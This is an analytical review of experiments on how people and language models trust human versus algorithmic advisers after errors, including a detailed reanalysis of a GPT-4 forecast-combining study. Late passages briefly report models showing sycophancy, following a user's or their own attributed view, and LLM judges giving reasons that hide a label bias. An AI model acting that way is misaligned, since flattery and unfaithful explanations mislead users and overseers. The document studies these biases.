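| Driving passengers | 8.88 | 52% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.68 | 45% |
| Choosing recipes for meal boxes | 7.87 | 61% |
| Matching people for dates | 6.33 | 75% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.52 | 76% |

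Across the three most serious services, 50.7 per cent chose the algorithm, compared with 70.8 per cent across the other three (p = 0.014). Filiz and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because they expected people to think harder when more was at stake. Students were most willing to give up the extra 10 points when failure could kill or imprison someone, which is when choosing the source more likely to succeed matters most.

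The experiment varies the stakes of the decision, not the size of an error. Participants chose without seeing either source fail, so the result is a gap that exists before any error and widens with the stakes. The researchers compared all ten ways of dividing the services into two groups of three, and only the division by seriousness produced a significant difference. This counts against some explanations other than seriousness, such as how familiar the task is, but custom largely follows the same division. Computers already produce most weather forecasts, while doctors and lawyers usually read scans and case files, and Tariq and colleagues found that people favour whichever source is customary.

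In four studies with almost 4,000 people, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2024) report that the stakes of a decision affected whether consumers would use an AI service agent. They attribute this to consumers feeling threatened when a lot could go wrong for them.

The stakes of a decision may affect which adviser people choose without affecting how they react to a mistake afterwards. When Renier and colleagues varied how badly a wrong rejection hurt the applicant, the difference between reactions to the human and the algorithm hardly changed. But their participants did not then choose between the two for another decision with the same stakes. A direct test would show people the same 20-point forecasting error, vary only the harm it caused, and measure how much weight they gave the adviser's next forecast.

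### Obviousness

In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson tested whether machines lose more trust when they fail at something people find easy. Their participants searched for targets with an automated aid. In one experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the other, it erred only on difficult trials or on both kinds, and its errors were either missed targets or false alarms.

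In both experiments, people who had seen the aid make easy errors trusted it less, disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, and performed worse overall. The effects were similar for missed targets and false alarms, so they depended on how easily people could have avoided the error themselves.

People's distrust had spread from the trials where they hardly needed the aid to those where they needed it most. This makes sense only if an aid that fails at easy tasks is probably worse at hard ones too. A program might miscount a closed ward and still be the best forecaster of a flu outbreak. The researchers suggest telling users an aid's specific limitations so that they can judge when it is more accurate than they are.

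Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures*, found a smaller effect when they varied task difficulty. In one study, 657 people forecast the prices of either stocks or cryptocurrencies over 12 rounds with advice from a computer system. The researchers told participants that cryptocurrency prices fluctuate more. The system's forecasts were almost perfect except in the sixth round, when they missed by almost 20 per cent. In the next round, participants forecasting stocks rated their trust in the system at 63.2 out of 100, and those forecasting cryptocurrencies rated it at 66.6 (p = 0.027). The difference remained when the researchers controlled for trust before the error.

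In the same study, half the participants read that the machine was an "AI" that learned, and half read that it was an "algorithmic" system that followed rules. After the error, trust in stock forecasts was 66.5 for the AI and 59.4 for the algorithm. Trust in cryptocurrency forecasts was 67.7 and 65.5, and that difference was not significant. Candrian and Scherer conclude that being called an algorithm is no longer a disadvantage when the task is difficult, but the gaps for the two tasks did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.122).

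In another of their studies, on students' grades, people thought an error by the algorithm was more likely to recur than an identical error by the AI. This supports the idea that people penalise an error less when they think its source can learn. Researchers who compare "a human" with "a machine" may therefore find a different gap between the two penalties depending on what they call the machine.

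How obvious an error is also depends on who sees it. In the fund experiment by Han and Ko, people with more financial knowledge lost more trust after the adviser's mistake, and regained more after an explanation. Everyone learned that the fund had lost money, but the knowledgeable participants may have had a clearer idea of whether a good adviser would have avoided the loss.

### Likeness to human error

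Two advisers can be right equally often but get different questions wrong. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) tested whether people prefer a machine that gets the same questions wrong as humans do. To find out which questions most people got wrong, they first asked 305 people to each answer one of three kinds of question: whether someone on a speed date wanted to see their partner again, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a person in a photograph was over 21.

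They then built machine aids that were equally accurate but made different errors. The human-like aid was wrong on the questions that people found hardest, another was wrong on those that people found easiest, and a third made its errors at random. In the main experiment, 596 other people answered 50 questions. For each question, they gave an answer, saw the aid's advice and could then change their answer. They learned the right answer after each of the first 25 questions but not after the last 25.

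| Aid's errors | Aid disagreed with the person's first answer | Person switched when the aid disagreed | Switches as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 26% | 43% | 11% |
| Random | 44% | 31% | 14% |
| Unlike human errors | 57% | 26% | 15% |

People were much more likely to accept advice that contradicted their own judgment when it came from the human-like aid than when it came from the aid with unhuman errors. They also rated the human-like aid as more useful and more predictable, and thought it was about 6 percentage points more accurate, although the two were equally accurate. But the human-like aid had less influence overall, because it usually agreed with what people already thought.

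The gap between 43 and 26 per cent may be partly rational, rather than purely a penalty for strange errors, because the human-like aid was more likely to be right when it disagreed with a person. Each question had two possible answers, so whenever a person and an aid disagreed, exactly one of them was right. Across the three tasks, the aids were right about 75 per cent of the time and people about 63 per cent, a difference of 12 points. The human-like aid disagreed on 25.6 per cent of questions, so it must have been right on (25.6 + 12)/2 = 18.8 per cent of all questions while the person was wrong, or 73 per cent of its disagreements. The same calculation gives 61 per cent for the aid with unhuman errors.

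People also found the strange errors easier to reject. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues estimated from a regression that people accepted wrong opposing advice about 34 per cent of the time from the human-like aid and 12 per cent from the aid with unhuman errors. For correct opposing advice, the figures were about 47 and 36 per cent, so the difference was twice as large for wrong advice. The unhuman errors were deliberately placed on questions that most people could answer, so the experiment varied how obvious the errors were as well as how human they were. The researchers could separate the two by comparing aids that both fail on easy questions, one by giving a wrong answer that people sometimes give and the other by giving one that nobody would. That would need questions with more than two answers.

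Every aid in the experiment was a machine, so the results don't show whether people would forgive a human adviser for the same strange errors. They do suggest that machines could lose more trust in ordinary use even if the label has no effect. This would happen if machines more often fail at things people find easy, because people react more strongly to those errors. An experiment that changes only the adviser's label removes this difference, so it can find no gap in lost trust even when machines lose more trust in practice.

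### Varying the error and the label together

To find out whether the penalty gap depends on the size of an error, researchers need to vary both the size and the human or machine label in the same experiment. In the hospital example, they could show each manager a miss of 5, 20 or 40 points from either the planner or the program.

| Size of the miss | Weight lost by the planner | Weight lost by the program | Penalty gap |
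|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.02 | 0.12 | −0.10 |
| 20 points | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 40 points | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Managers might respond like this if they expected the program to be perfect, excused small human slips and took a large miss from the planner as a sign of incompetence. A researcher who tested only the 5-point miss would report that people penalise machines more, and one who tested only the 40-point miss would report the reverse. Differences in error size could explain some of the disagreement between published experiments, but the experiments also differ in their tasks, labels and measures, so comparing them can't show whether they do.

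None of the experiments on people described above can identify an error size at which people start to penalise one source more, because each lacks part of this design. Dietvorst varied how far off the errors were but did not compare human and machine labels on the same errors. Madhavan and her colleagues, Candrian and Scherer, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues varied other features of the error but used only machines. Han and Ko compared human and AI advisers after one loss and after none, so they measured the penalty gap at only one error size. Bogert and colleagues used both labels, but their bad advice was always double the true number.

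Such an experiment would need a large sample. If each combination of error size and label has its own group, detecting a change in the penalty gap from one error size to another requires about four times as many participants as detecting a gap of the same magnitude at one size. The river experiment by Leffrang and colleagues had 87 participants and could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.38 or larger. It would need roughly 350 to detect a change of that size between a small and a large error, and far more to detect a change of realistic size. Researchers can put the same forecasts to a language model thousands of times, so they can test many error sizes on GPT-4 much more easily than on people.

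## An experiment on a language model that weighs human and machine forecasts

Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) put GPT-4 in the hospital manager's position, where it received two forecasts and combined them into one. They reported that GPT-4 gave human forecasts too little weight and penalised human errors more severely than machine errors, a pattern they call reverse algorithm aversion. Their figures show that GPT-4 gave the human slightly less weight at every size of error, but did not penalise the human's mistakes more heavily.

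The researchers were thinking of firms that can't give a language model their data because of privacy rules. Such a firm could still have the model combine forecasts that its employees and its own software have already made, for instance to set prices or discounts. If the model favoured one source because of its name, the firm's decisions would reflect that preference.

### How the experiment worked

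In each round, GPT-4 received two forecasts of the same quantity, the source of each forecast, and the previous round's true value and each source's error. It then gave a final forecast and scored its trust in each source and in itself. The researchers labelled a source as human or machine learning, or left it unlabelled. Some pairs had different labels and others had the same label. The researchers also reversed the order of the two sources and ran 200 rounds in each condition.

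The forecasting data came from *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021), in which the forecasters were students and online workers. That paper studied how to ask people for forecasts that an algorithm can use as inputs, although Feng and colleagues describe the dataset as evidence on how people rely on AI advice.

The experiment had three error settings. In the first, both sources made large errors of similar size. In the second, both made smaller errors of similar size. In the third, one source was less accurate than the other.

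The main measure was the weight each source had in the final forecast, and the two weights in a round sum to 100. When the final forecast lies between the two sources' forecasts, the weights follow from its position:

weight on source A = 100 × |final forecast − B's forecast| / |A's forecast − B's forecast|

Suppose the planner forecasts 85 per cent, the program forecasts 70 and GPT-4 answers 76. The weight on the planner is 100 × 6/15, or 40, and the weight on the program is 60.

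GPT-4 gave no first estimate, unlike the judges in most of the experiments on people, so each weight shows one source's influence relative to the other's. If the program makes a terrible forecast and loses 10 points of weight, the planner gains 10, even if GPT-4's assessment of the planner hasn't changed.

It also means that rounds with two identical labels provide little evidence of how the labels affect the weights. When both sources are human, their weights average 50 however much GPT-4 favours humans. Including these rounds in an average narrows the gap between the human and machine figures. Suppose GPT-4 gives humans a weight of 47 and machines 53 whenever it compares the two, and half of the weights for each label come from same-label rounds. The averages are then 48.5 and 51.5, so a gap of 6 points looks like a gap of 3.

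### The reported effect of the label

Feng and colleagues used regressions to estimate how each label changed a source's weight, after accounting for the size of its last error. The table compares each label with no label. The last column shows how much weight a source lost for each unit of error, in the dataset's units.

| Setting | Human label | Machine label | Weight lost per unit of error |
|---|---|---|---|
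| Similar large errors | −1.52 | −0.19 | 0.23 to 0.30, depending on the label |
| Similar small errors | −1.23 | −0.18 | 1.34 |
| Unequal errors, less accurate source first | −1.57 | −0.07 | 0.47 |
| Unequal errors, less accurate source second | −2.54 | +0.05 | 0.41 |

All of the human figures are statistically significant, and none of the machine figures are. The researchers interpret this as a penalty for human errors, but the figures are averages over all the rounds, including those right after a very good human forecast. The same result would appear if the model gave the human's forecasts less weight from the start, as in the baseline-gap pattern in the hospital example.

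### Testing for a heavier penalty

To find a penalty gap, we need to know whether a human's weight falls faster than a machine's as the error grows. The analysis of similar large errors gives a separate line for each label, where e is the source's error in the previous round:

unlabelled weight = 58.74 − 0.226e

human weight = 59.74 − 0.289e

machine weight = 61.52 − 0.301e

The table shows the weights that these lines predict.

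| Previous error | Unlabelled | Human | Machine | Human minus machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.74 | 59.74 | 61.52 | −1.78 |
| 20 | 54.22 | 53.96 | 55.50 | −1.54 |
| 60 | 45.18 | 42.40 | 43.46 | −1.06 |
| Weight lost between 0 and 60 | 13.56 | 17.34 | 18.06 | −0.72 |

The model gives the human less weight than the machine at every size of error, including zero, but an error lowers both weights by almost the same amount. An error of 20 lowers the human's weight by 5.78 points and the machine's by 6.02, so the penalty gap is −0.24, a slightly larger loss for the machine. The losses are also similar as a share of starting weight. An error of 60 lowers the human's weight by 29.0 per cent and the machine's by 29.4 per cent.

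The gap between the human and machine lines narrows slightly as the error grows, from 1.78 points to 1.06. It would widen if GPT-4 punished human errors more. The narrowing is probably noise, because the two slopes differ by 0.012, about the standard error on a single slope in the analyses of unequal errors. The experiment therefore shows a baseline gap but no sign of a steeper penalty for the human.

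Each line averages over the other source's errors. All three lines start near 60, not 50, because a source that was exactly right in the last round was usually paired with one that was wrong. The averaging is also why the human and machine weights in a row of the table don't sum to 100.

### Why the machine seemed to escape punishment

Feng and colleagues also report that GPT-4 penalised the machine, relative to an unlabelled source, only when its errors were extremely large. The source labelled as human starts 1.00 point above the unlabelled source and loses an extra 0.063 points for each unit of error, so it falls below the unlabelled source at an error of about 16 (1.00/0.063). The source labelled as a machine starts 2.78 points above and loses an extra 0.075 points per unit, so it falls below at an error of about 37.

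It takes a larger error to bring the machine's weight below the unlabelled source's than to do the same to the human's, because the machine starts with more weight. The machine loses weight from the first unit of error, at least as fast as the human does. An error of 20 lowers both weights by about 6 points. Comparing them only with the unlabelled source's weight after the error would make it seem that GPT-4 penalises the human and rewards the machine for the same mistake.

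The average effects of the labels also depend on how large the errors were. At an error of 40, the lines put the human 1.52 points below the unlabelled source and the machine 0.22 below, almost exactly the averages that the researchers report. At an error of 20, the human is only 0.26 below and the machine is 1.28 above. If the forecasters had been more accurate, the researchers could have reported a bonus for machines and hardly any penalty for humans from the same behaviour.

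The lines suggest that a source with either label loses more points for its errors. As the error grows from 0 to 60, an unlabelled source loses 13.56 points, while a labelled one loses about 17 or 18. It isn't obvious why labelling a source should have this effect.

The regressions fit straight lines, which assume that each additional unit of error reduces trust by the same amount. They can't reveal a sudden collapse in trust after a large miss, which Bayes' rule can produce. GPT-4 might have reacted differently to humans and machines at some sizes of error, and the regressions could have averaged that difference away.

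### Smaller errors

When both sources made smaller errors, the human label lowered the weight by 1.23 points and the machine label by 0.18. Feng and colleagues conclude that only the human was penalised, as in the first setting. However, this regression has a single slope for all sources, so the estimated effect of an error is the same for a human and a machine. It therefore can't show that human errors lower the weight more.

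The regression also compares each label with no label, but the difference between the human and machine labels is more relevant. That difference is 1.05 points. If each label appeared about equally often, its standard error would be roughly 0.58, and the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2.2 points in the machine's favour to 0.1 in the human's. The evidence for even a baseline gap is therefore borderline in this setting.

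Each unit of error seems to reduce a source's weight far more here, by 1.34 points compared with 0.23 to 0.30 in the first setting. GPT-4 may have favoured whichever source had been closer to the truth, which is a simpler explanation than the diminishing sensitivity Dietvorst and Bharti found in people. Because all the weights average 50, the typical error must have been about 7 here, whereas it was probably close to 40 in the first setting. An unlabelled source that was off by 10 would get a weight of about 47 here, where the other source had usually done better, and about 56 in the first setting, where the other source had usually done much worse.

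The analysis can't show how quickly a source regains weight after an error, because it relates each weight only to the error in the previous round. A source that failed badly two rounds ago but did well in the last one counts as a source that did well.

### Trust scores and weights

The trust scores measure GPT-4's stated trust, and the weights it gives the forecasts measure its revealed trust. In the large-error setting, GPT-4 gave less weight to the forecast labeled human, but its trust scores did not differ by label. The researchers conclude that a firm can't rely on the scores to tell how much influence a human forecast has.

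When errors were small, labelled sources got lower trust scores than unlabelled ones. An unlabelled source with no previous error scored about 76. The human label lowered the score by 2.36 points and the machine label by 1.44, and both effects were significant. The 0.92-point difference between the labels could be due to chance if the labels were about equally common. Each unit of error lowered the score by 2.19 points, about as much as the human label did.

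The machine label reduced stated trust without reducing weight. Part of this mismatch may arise because trust scores can fall for both sources at once, but weights can't. If GPT-4's trust in both labelled sources fell by the same small amount, the final forecast in a round with one human and one machine wouldn't change.

GPT-4 rated its trust in itself slightly higher when a source was labelled, by 0.74 points for a human label and 0.88 for a machine label. Only the increase for the machine label was significant at the 5 per cent level. We can infer little about reliance from these scores, because GPT-4 had no forecast of its own to compete with the other two.

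### Unequal errors and the order of the sources

Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers tested whether the order changed the effect of the label. They report that the human's disadvantage was 1.57 points when the less accurate source came first and 2.54 points when it came second. The order made almost no difference for the machine.

The human's disadvantage was significant in both positions, but that doesn't show that the order of the sources changed its size. The two estimates differ by 0.97, and their standard errors are 0.76 and 1.00. If they come from separate rounds, the standard error of the difference is about 1.26, so chance could easily explain the difference. The second analysis also uses half as many weights as the first (3,582 compared with 7,164), so the two may differ in more than the order of the sources.

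Feng and colleagues also probably printed one regression result twice. To show that the human gets less weight overall when the sources' errors are unequal, they cite a regression with a human effect of −1.234, a machine effect of −0.183 and a loss of 1.336 per unit of error. Every figure matches the regression for small, similar errors to the third decimal place, which two different sets of rounds would be very unlikely to produce. The two analyses by order have different figures, so this problem doesn't affect them.

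In the first setting, the only one with separate slopes for the human and the machine, errors reduce the weight given to each at nearly the same rate. The other settings don't establish a heavier penalty for human errors either, because each uses a single slope for all labels.

### How much the label mattered

A gap of 1 or 2 points is small compared with everything else that changed the weights. In the small-error setting, the label and the last error together explained about 20 per cent of the variation in weight. A typical weight still differed from the regression's prediction by about 16 points, more than ten times the effect of the human label. With forecasts of 85 and 70 per cent, moving 1.5 points of weight from one source to the other changes the final forecast by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

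Feng and colleagues warn that an AI system might dismiss a nurse's recommendation about which patients to treat first, and so delay urgent care. That would take a much larger effect than they measured. In the large-error setting, a human source with an error of 40 still had a predicted weight of 48 out of 100. The same-label rounds may have hidden part of the gap, but even if the true gap were twice as large, GPT-4 would still use the human forecast almost as much as the machine's.

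A small baseline gap could also be reasonable. The researchers object that GPT-4 gave humans less weight despite the two sources' comparable errors. But each prompt gave the errors from only one earlier round, so prior beliefs about human and machine forecasters should still strongly influence the weights. If statistical models usually forecast better than students and online workers, a weight of 48 for the human may be too high.

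The weight should depend on more than accuracy. Ibrahim and her co-authors point out that a less accurate human can still improve an algorithm's forecast by contributing information that the algorithm lacks. A ward planner who knows that a nearby clinic is closing on Monday deserves some weight, even after a week of poor forecasts. GPT-4 received only numbers and labels, so it couldn't tell when the human had extra information.

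The researchers could have tested whether the label leads to worse decisions by giving GPT-4 a long track record for each source and comparing its final forecasts with the best possible combination of the two sources' forecasts.

### Calling the source a "human expert"

Feng and colleagues suggest that firms could reduce the gap by describing the person as a "human expert" or an "expert analyst", but they report no test of this. They could easily have run the same rounds with "human expert" as a fourth label and compared the starting weight and the loss per unit of error.

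The most similar later experiment suggests that the word used to describe a source can have a strong effect. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four newer language models yes-or-no questions, along with answers that supposedly came from human experts, friends or other language models. The answers were right half the time under every label. On reading-comprehension questions where nine sources all gave the same wrong answer, the tested models agreed with it 36.5 per cent of the time if the sources were labelled as experts and 16.0 per cent if they were labelled as language models. Friends had about as much influence as language models, so the tested models were responding to expertise and not simply to the source being human.

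An effect of 20 percentage points isn't directly comparable with a gap in weights, but it suggests that the remedy could do more harm than the problem. A firm that relabels its planners as experts to correct a gap of 1 or 2 points might lead the model to follow them when they are wrong. The label would also be misleading for forecasters like those in the dataset, who were students and online workers.

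Bajaj and Tiganj didn't show the models any record of past errors, so their experiment can't show how the word "expert" changes the reaction to a mistake. The label could reduce the penalty if the model treats the error as an exception, or increase it if the model predicts that an expert's errors will be small.

### One model and one dataset

All of these results come from GPT-4, which is several generations old, and from a single set of forecasts. Running 200 rounds per condition makes the averages for that model more precise, but doesn't show that another model, or GPT-4 with a differently worded prompt, would behave the same way. The thousands of rounds also aren't equivalent to thousands of independent decision-makers in an experiment on people.

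No journal or conference version of the paper appears to exist. Feng's publication list, as of August 2026, includes three conference papers but not this one. A revised version could settle several open points by giving human and machine separate slopes in every setting, testing the two directly against each other, and replacing the duplicated regression.

Later experiments on language models address related questions with different designs. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) found that older models preferred to bet on algorithms, but this preference was smaller and only borderline significant in newer models. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) found that models followed wrong answers from AI peers more often than from unlabelled peers, while a human label made no significant difference.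 *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) found that one of seven newer models adjusted its reliance to a partner's record almost optimally, but the study did not compare human and machine labels.

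## Tests of which adviser language models choose

A slight preference for one source can decide the outcome when a language model must choose between two forecasts, but may have little effect when the model combines them. Bo and colleagues showed language models ten predictions each from a human expert and an algorithm, then had them bet on one of the two. They also asked the models to rate their trust in human experts and in algorithms. In 2024, the models rated human experts higher but mostly bet on the algorithm, often even when its record was much worse. In January 2026, newer models nearly always bet on the better source and rated algorithms slightly higher.

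### Trust ratings without a track record

Bo and colleagues used 26 tasks from Castelo, Bos and Lehmann's 2019 survey of people and one from the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. The tasks ranged from estimating air traffic to recommending music. For each one, a model rated from 1 to 100 how much it trusted an algorithm and how much it trusted a relevant human expert, such as a cardiologist for diagnosing a disease. The prompt included no information about how well either performed, so any difference between the ratings is a gap in baseline trust. The researchers gave each of eight models every task 100 times: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, and a smaller and a larger version each of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.

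All eight models rated the human higher on average, by 5 points (Claude 3 Sonnet) to 31 points (the larger Llama 3). Five of them rated the human significantly higher on every task, whereas people in the 2019 survey favoured the human on 77 per cent of tasks. The gap averaged 21 points for the smaller models and 16 for the larger ones.

"A cardiologist" sounds more qualified than "an algorithm", which may explain part of the gap. The gap narrowed when the researchers described the machine as a specialist too, for example as an "autonomous driving algorithm", and widened when they called it an "LLM agent". The models still favoured the human under both descriptions.

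The January 2026 tests used GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama 4 models. The average gap between ratings of the human and the algorithm was close to zero, and only GPT-5's was significant, in the algorithm's favour. Yet all six models gave the higher rating to the algorithm more often than to the human. Both results can occur if the models prefer algorithms slightly on many tasks and humans by more on fewer tasks. For example, if a model rates the algorithm 3 points higher on 18 tasks and the human 6 points higher on the other nine, the average gap is zero. Bo and colleagues found that the newer models still preferred humans for subjective tasks.

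### Bets after ten predictions from each source

For the bets, the researchers used six of the tasks: predicting air traffic, students' performance, heart disease, reoffending, romantic matches and film ratings. Each prompt listed ten yes-or-no predictions from the human and ten from the algorithm, along with what actually happened. The model then had to bet $100 on one of them getting the next case right. One source was right 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, and each was the better source in half the prompts. (In the example prompt that the researchers print, the weaker source is right six times out of ten, so the 50 per cent may be an average.)

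A model that always bet on the better source would choose the algorithm half the time. The 2024 models chose it in about 70 per cent of bets on students' performance and reoffending. Their preference for the algorithm was weakest for heart disease, where they chose it 53 per cent of the time and the cardiologist 35 per cent. They expressed no preference in the rest.

Bo and colleagues then estimated how often the models chose the better source. Their regression for 2024 gives

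log-odds of a correct bet = −0.78 + 2.04 × A + 1.52 × L + 0.58 × A × L

A is 1 if the algorithm is the better source and 0 if the human is. L is 1 for the larger model in each family and 0 for the smaller. Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−x). For a smaller model when the human is the better source, x is −0.78, so the probability is 31 per cent. The table gives approximate probabilities for a typical task, including those from the same regression on the newer models.

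| Models | Correct bets when the human was better | Correct bets when the algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | 99.6% |

When the human was better, the smaller 2024 models bet on the human less than half the time, and the larger ones still bet on the algorithm about a third of the time. But GPT-4 Turbo generally chose the better source, whether that was the human or the algorithm, and the smaller Llama 3.1 chose roughly at random.

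To check that the layout of the prompt hadn't caused the preference, the researchers repeated two of the tasks with two algorithms and no human. In one task they named the algorithms "Algorithm A" and "Algorithm B", and the models chose A 50 per cent of the time. In the other they used random strings of characters as names, and the models chose one of the two algorithms 52 per cent of the time. That figure excludes GPT-3.5 Turbo, which favoured that algorithm, a preference the researchers attributed to chance. These results support their view that the human and algorithm labels caused the preference in the main test. A version with two humans would also have shown whether the models read a human's record as accurately as an algorithm's.

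### How much of the preference remained in 2026

For the smaller models, the difference between the table's two columns fell from 47 percentage points to 5. The remaining preference for algorithms was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.06).

The change is smaller on the odds scale. In the smaller 2024 models, the odds of a correct bet were 7.7 times as high when the better source was the algorithm as when it was the human (e^2.04). In the smaller 2026 models, they were 4.3 times as high (e^1.46), though the p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 20. The newer models may therefore have improved mainly by reading the records better. Because one source had been right nine times and the other five, they could usually pick the better one without relying on the label. The label might have mattered more if one source had been right seven times and the other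 six, but Bo and colleagues didn't test records that close.

Some current models follow accuracy closely when the prompt states it. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, had 21 models assign projects to a human or an AI worker. Each prompt gave the difference in the two workers' expected accuracy, in steps of 5 points, and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with their usual work. When the stakes were high and accuracy favoured one worker but enjoyment the other, five of the models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, always chose the more accurate worker. That worker was sometimes the human and sometimes the AI, so in these cases no preference for either kind of worker outweighed even a 5-point difference in accuracy.

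When the stakes were low, however, 17 of the 21 models gave the human's enjoyment more weight, relative to accuracy, than human participants did. A model can therefore choose a less accurate human for reasons unrelated to trust.

### What the bets show about errors

When a 2024 model bet on the weaker algorithm, it chose an algorithm that had made about five errors over a human who had made one. This could mean that the human's single error counted for more than the algorithm's five, or that the model penalised every error equally but preferred algorithms.

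Suppose a language model's beliefs follow the Beta model and it starts with almost no opinion of either source, Beta(1, 1). After ten predictions from each, nine of the human's correct and five of the algorithm's, it should expect the human to be right 10/12 of the time, or 83 per cent, and the algorithm 6/12, or 50 per cent. For the human's figure to fall to 50 per cent, the human's one error would have to count nine times as much as each of the algorithm's, since (9 + 1)/(9 + 9 + 2) = 0.50.

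Now suppose instead that the model starts with a high opinion of algorithms, worth 45 correct predictions out of 50, and a low opinion of humans, worth five out of ten. It counts every error once. After the same records, its estimates are

algorithm: (45 + 5)/(50 + 10) = 83 per cent

human: (5 + 9)/(10 + 10) = 70 per cent

This model also bets on the algorithm, without any extra penalty for human errors.

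The results for the smaller 2024 models are better explained by a general preference for the algorithm. These models chose the algorithm about 69 per cent of the time when it was the weaker source and 78 per cent when it was the stronger. Swapping the two advisers' records moved their bets by only 9 percentage points. Since errors had so little effect on their choices, these models can't have been penalising human errors very precisely. The larger 2024 models responded to the records, choosing the algorithm 32 per cent of the time when it was weaker and 97 per cent when it was stronger, so either explanation is possible for them.

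To distinguish a general preference for algorithms from a heavier penalty for human errors, a researcher could first show the models a human and an algorithm with perfect records. With no errors to penalise, only a model with a general preference would have reason to favour the algorithm. The researcher could then add one error to each record. If bets on the algorithm rose from 60 to 75 per cent, for example, that would suggest a heavier penalty for the human's error.

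The share of bets is better evidence of which source a model prefers than of how strongly it prefers it, because the share can exaggerate the preference. A bet is all or nothing, so a model that rates the algorithm slightly better may choose it every time. Bo and colleagues also ran the 2024 models at a temperature of 0.3. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and a low value makes the most likely answer even more likely. A model that would otherwise choose the algorithm 60 per cent of the time would choose it about 79 per cent of the time at 0.3.

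### Stated and revealed trust

Bo and colleagues compared how often each model favoured the human in its ratings and in its bets, on the tasks that both tests included. In 2024, all eight models favoured the human 1.3 to 8.5 times as often in their ratings as in their bets. In 2026, all six models favoured the human less often in their ratings.

The reversal reflects the models' ratings more than their bets. The human was the better source in half the prompts, so a model that always bets on the better source chooses the human 50 per cent of the time, regardless of its trust ratings. As the newer models' bets approached 50 per cent, the comparison came to depend on whether their ratings favoured the human more or less than half the time.

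The ratings and the bets were also based on different information, because only the bets came with a track record. A person could sensibly trust cardiologists more than algorithms in general and still bet on an algorithm that had just outperformed one. The 2024 models were inconsistent because they rated humans higher and then bet against humans with much better records. To isolate the difference between stated and revealed trust, a researcher would need to ask for both a rating and a bet after the same ten predictions.

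A model's explanation of its choice may be no more reliable than its ratings. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had GPT-4o and five other older models choose the better of two answers and give a reason. They then swapped the authorship labels on the answers. The models tended to prefer answers labelled as human to those labelled as an LLM's, and answers labelled as an expert's to both. Their reasons almost never mentioned the label, so a firm that read only the explanations would probably miss the bias.

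### When a human and an AI give different answers

In their second experiment, Bajaj and Tiganj also set a human directly against a language model. The prompt said that the two had given opposite answers to a yes-or-no question and that they were right equally often. The tested model had already answered each question without advice. It changed its answer on only 4 to 13 per cent of questions, depending on the task and how the prompt described the human. The table shows how many of these changes were towards the human's answer.

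| Task | Human described as a friend | Human described as an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 40% | 91% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 38% | 95% |
| Moral judgement | 28% | 81% |

The models nearly always chose an expert over the language model, but usually chose the language model over a friend. This may be consistent with the 2024 bets, in which models often chose "an algorithm" over experts such as cardiologists. Bo and colleagues' models rated an "LLM agent" lower than a plain algorithm, and a statistical formula is better suited to predicting heart disease than to answering a question about a passage of text. A model might therefore rank an expert above a chatbot but below a formula, at least for some tasks.

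The human's relationship to the model matters too. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tested models on moral questions by attributing the same view to the model itself, its user or another AI. GPT-4o came to favour the view over its original answer 91 per cent of the time when the view was attributed to GPT-4o itself, 44 per cent when it was attributed to the user and 17 per cent when it was attributed to another AI. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed the same order with smaller gaps (80, 61 and 49 per cent).

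The gaps were smaller again in five newer models. The difference between a view attributed to the model and one attributed to another AI ranged from 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 27 for Qwen-3.7-Max. The user's advantage over another AI also isn't clear evidence that models prefer humans, because developers train chatbots to be helpful to their users. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models follow an unsupported claim more often when it comes from the user than from a neutral third party.

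### The same argument or text under different labels

Unlike these tests, *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) compares reactions to errors with reactions to good work under the same label. It used comments on news articles, some of which contained a logical fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Each of 505 people saw all their comments under one label, such as "written by human" or "written by AI", or under no label, and rated how logical each comment was on a five-point scale.

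People rated the sound comments at about 3.8 whatever the label. The faulty ones averaged 3.35 when labelled as human-written and 2.53 when labelled as AI-written. A fallacy therefore lowered the rating by about 0.5 points under the human label and about 1.3 under the AI label. Without a label, people rated the faulty comments at 2.40, close to the AI-label figure, so the human label seems to have made people more lenient, rather than the AI label making them harsher.

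Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models also rated faulty comments lower, but the reduction didn't depend significantly on the label. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether newer language models penalise the same error differently depending on its labelled source. However, the ratings only concern the quality of one argument, and a model could rate two arguments equally but still rely more on one author in future.

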